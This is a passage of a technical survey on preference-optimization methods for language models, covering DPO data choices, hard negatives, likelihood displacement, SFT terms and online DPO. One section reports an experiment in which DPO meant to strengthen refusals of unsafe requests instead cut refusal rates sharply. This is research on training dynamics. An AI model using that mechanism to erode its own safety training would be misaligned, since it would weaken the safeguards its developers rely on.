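*Tulu 3* tested whether preference pairs should include responses from the SFT model about to undergo DPO. It compared three datasets built from the same prompts. The first used only responses from other models, the second paired one response from the SFT model with one from another model, and the third mixed both kinds of pair so that each model contributed equally. Including the SFT model's responses improved average performance over the dataset without them. Even so, only 19,444 of the 271,409 pairs (about 7%) in the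 final dataset for the 8-billion-parameter model are labeled on-policy.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than the quality of either. In their simplest experiment, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model made nearly every word a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the count to 1.1, while pairs with three headings on each side barely changed the original count. The model had learned the direction of the difference and extrapolated far beyond the examples, which is useful when the preferred responses are better in a way that should be increased, such as accuracy.

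The main experiment used the same SFT model and prompts as Tülu 3. Each chosen response came from a small model, and each rejected response came from an even smaller model of the same family. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Chosen model's own score | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
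| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Many models | 63.0 |

Pairs from two small Qwen models matched a dataset built with models of 70 billion parameters or more and about $10,000 of GPT-4o labels. GPT-4o rated the chosen responses 3.98 out of 5 on average, against 4.44 for those in the original dataset. The recipe assumes that the larger model's response is better, and GPT-4o agreed in 80.5% of pairs. Using GPT-4o's own labels instead brought no overall improvement (62.9). The recipe also matched the original preference data for another model, OLMo 2 7B.

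Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen sizes, to separate the effect of the quality gap between responses from that of their absolute quality. Performance rose as the gap widened to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. The quality of the chosen response also mattered, but mostly up to the level of the model being trained. Two datasets made the model worse. Both used the 72B model's responses as the chosen ones, with rejected responses from the 32B model in one and the 14B model in the other. The probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell during training on these datasets, and the researchers suspect that DPO was suppressing responses better than the model's own.

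They also give a theoretical account, using a simple classifier in place of a language model. Each classifier is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the correct one. If $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the better and the worse teacher, training moves the student on average along

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

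Errors that both teachers share cancel in the subtraction, and the difference points partly in the correct direction because $\theta_c$, the more accurate teacher, is closer to it. A student that is 80% accurate can therefore learn from teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve the student. The proof assumes that the teachers' errors are random, but real language models learn from overlapping data and may share errors with the student.

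The two experiments are compatible. *Tulu 3* shows that adding a model's own responses can improve a dataset, while Geng and colleagues show that a dataset can do equally well without them. They did not test whether on-policy responses would have improved their small-model pairs. The Tülu 3 result might also be partly due to a larger quality gap between paired responses, since replacing a stronger model's response with one from the 8B SFT model probably widened that gap in many pairs.

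Other experiments suggest that the answer depends on the model. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models on either UltraFeedback's responses or their own, with the same preference model labeling both. Llama 3 8B Instruct started with a 24.6% win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and reached 34.0% with its own responses, compared with 27.7% with UltraFeedback's. Zephyr 7B, which had undergone only SFT, started at 8.1% and reached 20.8% with UltraFeedback's responses, but only 13.7% with its own. After training on UltraFeedback's responses, it reached 33.3% with a further round on its own responses and 23.8% with more UltraFeedback data. Phi-2, the smallest model, barely improved with UltraFeedback's responses and got worse with its own. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied responses and later benefits from good ones of its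 own.

*CroCo* (2026) makes a stronger case for on-policy data. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own responses. When trained on responses from the smaller aya-3B model, it gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing, although aya-3B itself improved in 11 settings when trained on those responses. *CroCo* attributes the difference to which model wrote the data rather than its quality. However, responses good enough to teach a 3B model may be too weak for a 9B one, which would agree with Geng and colleagues' finding about chosen responses below the trained model's level.

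Mixing sources may be the safest choice. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found little difference between on-policy and off-policy DPO and got the best results from a balanced mixture. *AIR* (2025) found that when half of the responses were on-policy, performance dropped substantially if those responses were all chosen or all rejected. Authorship then predicts the label perfectly, so the model can learn to recognize its own writing instead of judging quality. CLAIR and Open Character Training also use the model's own responses only as rejected ones, although the two responses in a CLAIR pair share text, which leaves less room for this shortcut.

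### Choosing harder rejected responses

When a prompt has several worse responses, a developer must choose which to pair with the better one. Developers often take the lowest-rated response, which gives the widest gap in ratings. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses hard negatives, which are rejected responses that rank highly under the policy's implicit reward.

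Their argument starts from the InfoNCE form of the DPO loss, with chosen response $y_0$ and $M$ rejected ones:

$$-\hat r_\theta(x,y_0) + \log\sum_{i=0}^{M} e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_i)}$$

The second term estimates a normalizing constant, much like $Z(x)$ in the derivation of DPO. Its gradient is an average in which responses with high implicit rewards count most, so a rejected response with a low implicit reward contributes little to the estimate. The researchers borrow a remedy from contrastive divergence, an older method for training models whose normalizing constant is unknown. Their algorithm, MC-PO, draws the rejected response from the candidates with probability

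$$w_i = \frac{e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_j)}}$$

Three candidates with implicit rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 would have probabilities of 55%, 33% and 12%. As training lowers a response's implicit reward relative to the others, its probability falls and responses with higher rewards become more probable.

Using hard negatives is compatible with the advice to use wide gaps. The gap in delta learning is the difference in quality as rated by a judge, whereas a negative is hard if the policy gives it a high implicit reward. A response can be far worse than the chosen one and still have a high implicit reward, which is the kind of mistake DPO should correct.

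Chen and colleagues tested this on Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt. They always used the top response as the chosen one and discarded the second to avoid doubtful labels. With an SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B, DPO with a random rejected response won 33.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and 60.3% on Arena-Hard, while MC-PO won 35.8% and 63.8%. Always using the candidate with the lowest implicit reward as the rejected response did worse and gave more variable results. With three rejected responses at once, MC-PO reached 37.4% and 66.2%, while random selection improved little. MC-PO's selection step added about 30% to training time.

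Gains were smaller when all the candidates came from the model being trained, because they were too similar to offer much choice. Similarity can also do harm. DPO's win rates fell to 1.1% and 3.2% when the rejected response was a copy of the chosen one with two tokens swapped. Other methods based on small edits may carry the same risk, although a CLAIR revision is meant to correct a real fault, whereas swapping two random tokens teaches the model nothing useful. When the corrupted copy was one of several candidates, MC-PO had a win rate of 29.0% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 23.6% for random selection, so it reduced the damage but did not remove it.

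### Faults in published datasets

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, November 2025) provides a test of Lambert's view that data matter more than the loss. It compares five open datasets, using the same DPO settings for each and averaging scores across 14 benchmarks. A Llama 3.1 8B model scored 50.1 after SFT. After DPO, it scored 54.0 with the Tülu 3 data, 52.1 with the ORPO mixture, 51.4 with UltraFeedback, 50.4 with HelpSteer and 50.2 with a set of code pairs. The gain from DPO thus ranged from 0.1 to 3.9 points depending on the dataset, although the datasets also differ greatly in size.

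The researchers then used a language model to label each prompt's topic, difficulty and quality, and a separate reward model to score both responses in each pair. In every dataset except the code pairs, the reward model scored the chosen response higher only 70% to 80% of the time. HelpSteer had the smallest differences between responses, and 35% of its prompts were of average quality or worse, often because they were vague or lacked context.

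Djuhera and colleagues treat the other 20% to 30% of pairs as misordered. That claim is too strong, because reward models also make mistakes and some of these pairs must be close enough that competent judges would disagree. A disputed label may still be a good reason to drop a pair, whichever judge is right.

The first filter kept pairs with a good prompt and a fairly high-scoring chosen response that the reward model preferred. It also removed duplicates. The remaining 170,000 pairs scored 54.2, barely above the Tülu 3 data, and did worse on code and instruction-following. The filter had removed too many useful examples of some tasks. Adding 17,000 mathematics and code pairs raised the score to 55.4, and another 3,000 pairs, mostly requests for information and reasoning problems with only average prompts, raised it to 56.0.

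The final dataset, UltraMix, is 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 data, but all eight models tested scored higher when trained on UltraMix, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. Some of that advantage may be specific to the benchmarks, because the researchers chose what to add to the first version after seeing where it led to poor scores on the same tests.

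## Combining a contrastive objective with supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes before a contrastive stage, because a model learns little from comparisons if it can't yet produce reasonable responses. Some recipes also add an SFT loss to the contrastive stage, mainly to keep the chosen response's probability from falling.

### Why SFT comes first

DPO normally uses the SFT model as its reference policy. The best policy under the RLHF objective is the reference with each probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. A response that starts out extremely unlikely can therefore stay unlikely despite a high reward. Suppose good answers to a question have a reward 1 higher than all other text, and $\beta = 0.1$. Their odds grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If a pretrained model gives a good answer one time in a million, the best policy gives one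 only about 2% of the time. If SFT first raises that probability to 1%, the best policy gives one 99.6% of the time.

SFT also makes it practical to collect comparisons. When a model answers well one time in a hundred, two samples will both be bad for 98% of prompts, and annotators can only pick the less bad one. Demonstrations avoid this problem because SFT doesn't depend on what the model samples. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the SFT gradient matches that of a reinforcement learning problem in which only the demonstrated response receives a reward, equal to one divided by its current probability. A response with a probability of 0.001 would receive a reward of 1,000, which makes up for how rarely the model would sample it.

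Xu and colleagues' experiments with LLaMA-7B fit this account. DPO on the same pairs worked better when it started from an SFT model than from the pretrained one, although the SFT model had also seen more data.

### When the chosen response loses probability

As the earlier worked example showed, the DPO loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely. Lambert shows this in a DPO run on the 1-billion-parameter Olmo model. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

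Researchers had previously attributed this effect to limited model capacity, interference between many training examples or tokens, or the initial SFT stage. Razin and colleagues tested a case too simple for most of these causes to apply. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to respond with a single token expressing agreement or disagreement. After one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on just one prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

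| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" and other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" and other forms of "sure" |

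When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability mostly went to harmless variants of the chosen token. When they had similar meanings, the probability often went to tokens that meant the opposite of the chosen one. Results were similar without the SFT stage and with IPO in place of DPO.

Their explanation starts from the dot product of internal state $h$ and token vector $e$ that gives each token its score. Training on a pair of tokens moves $h$ along the difference $d = e_c - e_r$ between the chosen and the rejected token's vectors. For a small step, this movement changes the log-probability of any token $z$ in proportion to

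$$e_z\cdot d \;-\; \sum_v \pi(v\mid x)\, e_v\cdot d$$

A token gains probability only if its vector's dot product with $d$ exceeds the probability-weighted average across tokens. Suppose the vectors are $(-1, 1)$ for "No", $(-1, -1)$ for "Never" and $(1, 2)$ for "Yes", with probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%. The first coordinate represents negation, which "No" and "Never" share, so subtracting the "Never" vector from the "No" vector cancels it and leaves $d = (0, 2)$. The dot products with $d$ are 2, −2 and 4, and their weighted average is 2.2. "Yes" therefore becomes more likely and "No" less likely, even though training should favor "No".

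Training also changes the token vectors themselves. This change always pushes the chosen token's probability up, so the probability falls only when the first effect is larger. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" had a component of length 0.16 along the "No" vector and one of length 3.14 perpendicular to it, so almost none of the movement was along the "No" vector.

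### Predicting which pairs cause it

For longer responses, the internal states along the way also matter. Let $H_c$ be the sum of the model's internal states as it predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

$$\text{CHES}(y_c, y_r) = H_c\cdot H_r - \lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

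The theory predicts more displacement at higher scores. If $H_c = (3, 1)$, a rejected response with $H_r = (4, 1)$ has a score of 3, while one with $H_r = (1, 3)$ has a score of −4. The derivation treats internal states as freely adjustable and describes only the immediate effect of a training step, so the prediction needed an experimental test.

The researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and ran DPO on each group separately. In every model tested, the chosen responses' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores, while in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. Two other measures of similarity, the number of edits separating the responses and the dot product of their final internal states, did not predict displacement.

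Response length complicates this result. Nearly all the dot products between internal states are positive, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms to $H_c\cdot H_r$ and raises the score. In the highest-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. The comparison with the two rival measures doesn't show how well length alone would have predicted displacement. Razin and colleagues used a length-corrected version of the score for filtering.

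### Training to refuse, with fewer refusals

Razin and colleagues then looked for harm in a realistic setting. They tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, the model generated two responses, and a judge model labeled each as a refusal or not. The researchers preferred refusals to other responses and used a reward model to break ties.

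After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts had dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Both rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Training often involves a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, but nothing in this training data rewarded helpfulness.

The likely cause is that both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Training on such a pair is like training a model to prefer "No" over "Never", since making one refusal less likely also makes what it shares with the other less likely. Refusal rates dropped when the researchers trained only on these pairs, and also when they trained only on pairs of two non-refusals.

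This experiment doesn't show that DPO usually makes models less safe. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved many models' ability to follow instructions, which suggests that displacement is often benign. The risk is greatest when a developer samples pairs from a model that already behaves mostly as intended, because many of those pairs will differ only slightly.

### Where the lost probability goes

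Ren and Sutherland's *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024) gives a second account, based on what happens when training lowers the probability of a response that is already unlikely. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 25%, 4% and 1%, and the last one belongs to the rejected response. A gradient step of size 1 lowers that token's score by 0.99 and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities, by 0.70, 0.25 and 0.04. The new probabilities are 79%, 18%, 2.3% and 0.2%. Only the most likely token has become more likely, and most of its gain came from the second and third tokens rather than the rejected one.

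Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the rejected response is very unlikely, as responses written by other models often are. Over many steps, it concentrates probability on the outputs the model already favored. Ren and Sutherland link it to the repetitive text some models produce after long DPO runs.

The two accounts apply to different parts of a response. At the first token where the chosen and rejected responses differ, the upward push on one token and the downward push on the other have canceling effects on every other token's score, so the scores alone cause no squeezing. After that point, the model is continuing from different texts, and nothing offsets the push on the rejected response. Of the two accounts, therefore, only the one based on token vectors can explain Razin and colleagues' single-token experiments.

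Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to train on both the chosen and the rejected responses during SFT, so the rejected responses are no longer so unlikely when DPO begins. This gives DPO substantial probability to reduce, although it seems odd to teach a model its bad examples first.

### Adding an SFT term to the loss

A more common remedy adds a weighted SFT loss on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$$

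In 2024, Liu and colleagues proposed such a loss, called regularized preference optimization (RPO). They derived it to protect against over-optimization, with the SFT term keeping the policy close to responses that the data cover. Meta's Llama 3 recipe also included an SFT term.

In the earlier worked example, DPO lowered the chosen response's log-probability from −40 to −41 and the rejected one's from −38 to −45. If the chosen response has 20 tokens, its SFT loss per token rises from 2.00 to 2.05, while the DPO loss falls by about 0.26. The combined loss therefore falls unless the SFT weight $\alpha$ exceeds about 5. If the SFT term sums over tokens instead of averaging, it rises by 1, and the combined loss falls only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.26.

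A small weight can still change how training proceeds, because the policy could lower the combined loss further by raising the log-probability of the chosen response. At the end of the example, DPO pushes this log-probability up with a strength of about 0.035 ($\beta$ times the gradient weight). An SFT term with $\alpha = 1$ adds 1/20, or 0.05, which more than doubles the push.

Contrastive preference optimization (CPO), developed for machine translation in 2024, drops the reference policy and relies on the SFT term to hold the model in place:

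$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \beta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big) - \log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$$

In the example, the first term falls by 0.29 and the second rises by 1, so this form of the CPO loss would increase overall.

DPO-Positive, from Pal and colleagues (2024), applies a penalty only when the chosen response drops below its reference probability:

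$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\left(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_r) - \beta\lambda\max\Big(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}\Big)\right)$$

With $\lambda = 5$, the penalty in the example is 0.5, which cuts the margin from 0.6 to 0.1 and raises the loss from 0.44 to 0.64. If the chosen log-probability had instead risen by 1 and the rejected one had fallen by 5, there would be no penalty and the loss would be 0.44. DPO gives both outcomes the same loss of 0.44. When the chosen response's probability is below its reference value, DPO-Positive pushes the chosen log-probability up $1+\lambda$ times as strongly as it pushes the rejected one down.

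Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in 2024, merges the SFT and contrastive stages into one and needs no reference policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\frac{1}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_c)}{\text{odds}(y_r)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. If both responses in the example have 20 tokens, the contrastive part falls from 0.75 to 0.59 and the SFT part rises by 0.05. The total loss falls only if $\lambda$ is above 0.3. At $\lambda = 0.1$, ORPO is mostly SFT with a mild contrastive correction. Merging the stages saves a training run, but Gorbatovski and colleagues found that single-stage ORPO did worse than methods with a separate SFT stage.

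Using any of these SFT terms assumes that the chosen response is worth imitating. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, the model learned from pairs in which both responses came from small models, and the chosen one was merely the better of the two. An SFT term on such data would also train the model to imitate the small models' writing. DPO-Positive has less of this risk because its penalty disappears once the chosen response returns to its reference probability.

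### Evidence for the SFT term, and for filtering

In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues compared adding an SFT term with two changes to the data. One replaced the model's own responses with "gold" responses from various models, labeled by human raters. The other kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. The table shows the average change in the chosen responses' log-probability.

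| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on gold responses | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |

The SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did. The chosen responses still lost a great deal of probability after filtering. Much of it presumably went to other refusals, which would make the displacement harmless. A drop in the chosen response's log-probability is therefore an unreliable measure of harm, and a remedy that prevents this drop may not be the one that most improves behavior.

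A drawback of filtering is that it discarded 95% of the data. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more was kept. The filter tended to remove pairs in which both responses were refusals or neither was, so a developer could probably get much of the benefit by dropping pairs with matching labels, without computing a similarity score. General preference data have no refusal labels, and Razin and colleagues did not test whether filtering by CHES helps on such data.

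*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the difficult pairs but training on them with SFT instead of DPO. Its method, MixDPO, first runs DPO on pairs whose quality ratings differ clearly, starting with the largest differences, and then runs SFT on the chosen responses from the remaining pairs. On UltraFeedback, the remaining pairs were the 7,387 with ratings less than 0.5 apart. The table compares methods that start from the same SFT models, using win rates (%) judged by GPT-4.1. The AlpacaEval 2 figures correct for length.

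| Training after SFT | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| DPO | 9.4 | 20.4 | 5.1 | 10.0 |
| CPO | 4.3 | 12.8 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| ORPO | 5.4 | 14.4 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| MixDPO | 14.4 | 16.6 | 7.7 | 10.2 |

CPO and ORPO, which both include an SFT term, did worse than plain DPO in every column. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the SFT term, because both methods also drop the reference policy and ORPO uses a different score. But it does show that keeping the chosen response's probability from falling doesn't guarantee a better model.

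MixDPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with both models, but on Arena-Hard it did worse with Llama and about the same with Mistral. It is also sensitive to how much of the data goes to SFT. When Pang and colleagues raised the threshold so that half the pairs went to SFT, Llama's AlpacaEval 2 score fell to 3.8, almost the same as before DPO, so a long SFT stage after DPO can apparently undo most of DPO's gains.

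Researchers were still looking for better remedies for displacement in 2026. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes it as a critical problem for direct methods. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to the implicit reward not being normalized and adds a term that conserves the total probability of the two responses in a pair. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence used to derive the DPO loss. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reduces the gradient on the rejected response according to the pair's current probabilities, which addresses the squeezing effect more directly than an SFT term does.

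### When SFT alone is enough

A contrastive stage usually improves a model's performance in general conversation. DPO improved on the SFT models in every column of the table above, though it had the benefit of extra data and training. Zhao and colleagues controlled for this in a summarization experiment, and SLiC-HF still improved the model far more than further SFT on the chosen responses did, although its summaries were also longer. But Pang and colleagues found that DPO on a dataset of only 7,000 pairs lowered Llama's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score from 3.7 to 2.9.

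The company Nous Research released two versions of its model *Nous Hermes 2*, one trained with SFT only and the other with SFT and DPO, and invited users to find out which worked better for them. It used SFT alone for a later model, Arete-27B, which it released in November 2026.

Arete-27B is a modified version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. According to Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026), it was meant to reduce refusals, evasions and Chinese government framing in answers on political topics. Razzaq's *Nous Research Releases Arete-27B* (2026) reports that training used no reinforcement learning or preference optimization. The training set contained 29,236 answers from the teacher, Thinking Machines' open model Inkling. *Arete-27B* (2026), a post on a Korean PyTorch forum, describes the same method and reports a total of about 52.8 million tokens over two passes through the data.

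Nous Research tested the model on 803 prompts, with another language model as the judge. The share of answers that adopted the Chinese state's position fell from 22% to 0.9%, close to the teacher's 0.3%. The average score for stating documented facts rose from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5, well below the teacher's 3.96. Razzaq reports that performance on a test of agent tasks hardly changed, going from 65.8% to 65.6%. All the training and test prompts were in English, so the results may not hold in Chinese.

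SFT suited this task because the teacher could demonstrate the wanted behavior almost perfectly. The model had little need to learn from fine distinctions between acceptable answers, and an answer that states the facts plainly is unlikely to repeat the official line. Qwen3.8-27B was already a capable assistant, so Arete-27B is evidence that SFT can correct a specific behavior in a finished model. It is only weak evidence about whether SFT alone could turn a pretrained model into a capable assistant.

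Nous Research did not report a contrastive version for comparison, though its data would allow one. The released dataset has 34,878 prompts, each with an answer from Inkling and an answer from Qwen. These answers could serve as preference pairs, with Inkling's as the chosen response and Qwen's as the rejected one. DPO on these pairs might close some of the remaining gap in factual accuracy, or it might only teach the model to sound like Inkling, since the chosen response would always be Inkling's.

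## Combining a contrastive objective with reinforcement learning

Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO to replace reinforcement learning, but many post-training recipes now use both. They can apply the two methods in either order, alternate between them, or combine them in a single update.

### Five arrangements

The simplest arrangement is to replace RLHF with a contrastive loss. Training needs no reward model, value model or sampling, so anyone with a preference dataset can run it on modest hardware. Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 were trained this way with DPO. However, the policy gets no feedback on responses outside the dataset.

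A contrastive stage can also come before reinforcement learning, as in Tülu 3, which runs SFT, DPO and then RLVR. The preference data cover qualities that a program can't check, such as tone, and RLVR then improves performance on tasks with verifiable answers. A stronger starting policy also gives RLVR more correct responses to learn from. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 responses has a 15% chance of containing at least one correct response. At a 10% success rate, the chance is 81%.

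In the reverse order, a short preference stage after reinforcement learning can repair answers that are correct but hard to read or impolite, because a checker that rewards only correctness does nothing to prevent these faults. For Llama 4 (2025), Meta ran a light DPO stage after online reinforcement learning to fix remaining problems with response quality. Such a stage has to be light because the DPO loss measures only the responses in its pairs, so it would not reflect a decline in mathematical ability.

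In the fourth arrangement, the policy repeatedly generates new responses, a reward model or checker labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The fifth combines a contrastive loss and a reinforcement learning loss in the same update, so that neither kind of training can undo the effects of the other.

The order of post-training stages can matter a great deal, because a stage that improves a model can leave it a worse starting point for the next one. In *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in different ways before on-policy distillation from a 14-billion-parameter teacher. After RLVR, the model's average accuracy was 38.5%, but distillation lowered it to 28.4%. A brief SFT stage improved the model much less by itself, but distillation then raised its accuracy to about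 35%. The study did not include a contrastive stage, so it doesn't show whether DPO should come before or after RLVR.

### Online and iterative DPO

In online DPO, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one, the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one, and the policy takes a training step on the pair. Iterative DPO does the same in larger batches, generating responses to a whole set of prompts and training on all of them before sampling again. Both use a reward model, which DPO had removed, but neither needs a value model.

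Developers must also decide whether to keep the original reference policy or replace it with the latest policy at each round. If every round reaches its optimum and then becomes the reference for the next, the policy after $k$ rounds is

$$\pi_k(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the optimum of a single run with $\beta/k$ in place of $\beta$. In the earlier example with two possible responses, the better one started at 40% and reached 64% at $\beta = 1$. A second round would raise it to 83% and a third to 93%. Replacing the reference loosens the KL penalty a little more each time, even though $\beta$ stays the same.

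Over repeated rounds, each round's policy also determines which comparisons train the next one. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that DPO has a single optimum for any sampling distribution that covers every response, though this optimum generally has no explicit formula. When preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, the optimum can change with the sampling distribution.

### Separating fresh data from the loss

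Unlike DPO, PPO trains on fresh responses, and it also uses a different loss. Early comparisons often changed both at once. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found that PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in general domains. Better preference data made a larger difference, up to 8 points on instruction-following and truthfulness. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found that a well-tuned PPO outperformed DPO on dialogue and competitive programming. They argued that DPO can favor responses outside its training data.

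Two other studies from 2024 tried to explain the gap. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues) found that methods that sample from the current policy or lower the probability of bad responses outperform those that only imitate good responses from a fixed dataset. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues) found that online training kept its advantage with both contrastive and non-contrastive losses, and with larger models. The offline policies were better than the online ones at telling which of two responses was preferred, but worse at writing responses.

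Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) separate the two effects more directly in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They used the same DPO loss throughout but varied how fresh the responses were, by copying the policy's latest weights to the model that generated them after every $s$ training steps. Fully online training has $s = 1$, while offline training never updates the generator, so all its responses come from the starting model. They also ran GRPO fully online.

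All runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each pair consisted of a random correct response and a random incorrect one. For general instructions, the prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and a reward model picked the best and worst responses. The table gives percentages, and GPT-4 was the judge for the last two columns.

| Training | Steps between updates to the generator | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
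|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 21.3 |
| Offline DPO | Never updated | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.3 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 59.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 60.7 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 55.0 |

Moving from offline to online DPO, with the same loss, added 5 points on Math500 and 22 on Arena-Hard. When both methods used fresh data, online DPO beat GRPO by 0.6 points on Math500, within the standard error, and by 5 on Arena-Hard. With GPT-4o as the judge, however, GRPO led on Arena-Hard, scoring 54.3% to online DPO's 50.4%. Fresh data therefore mattered much more than the choice between these two losses.

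The offline responses came from the same model before it was trained, so they were on-policy at the first step. The gap between offline and online DPO therefore measures the effect of the data becoming stale, not the effect of training on another model's writing. The comparison with GRPO is also imperfect, because GRPO learned from every response in a group, while DPO used only two.

The semi-online results are the most useful in practice. On mathematics, updating the generator every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step. A developer can therefore generate many responses in parallel and train on them without synchronizing generation and training at every step. Yao and colleagues argue in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* that methods like GRPO can also use older responses if training regularizes the updates and controls which responses the policy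 learns from.

Online DPO can also combine different sources of reward. Lanchantin and colleagues mixed mathematics and conversation prompts in the same batch, using a checker to label responses to the mathematics prompts and a reward model to label responses to the conversation prompts. This model did better on average across the two kinds of task than models trained on only one.

### Two losses in one update

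Baidu's model page *ERNIE 4.5 300B A47B PT* lists SFT, DPO and a modified reinforcement learning method called unified preference optimization (UPO) among the methods in its post-training. In outline, UPO adds a DPO-style loss on pairs of responses to the PPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$$

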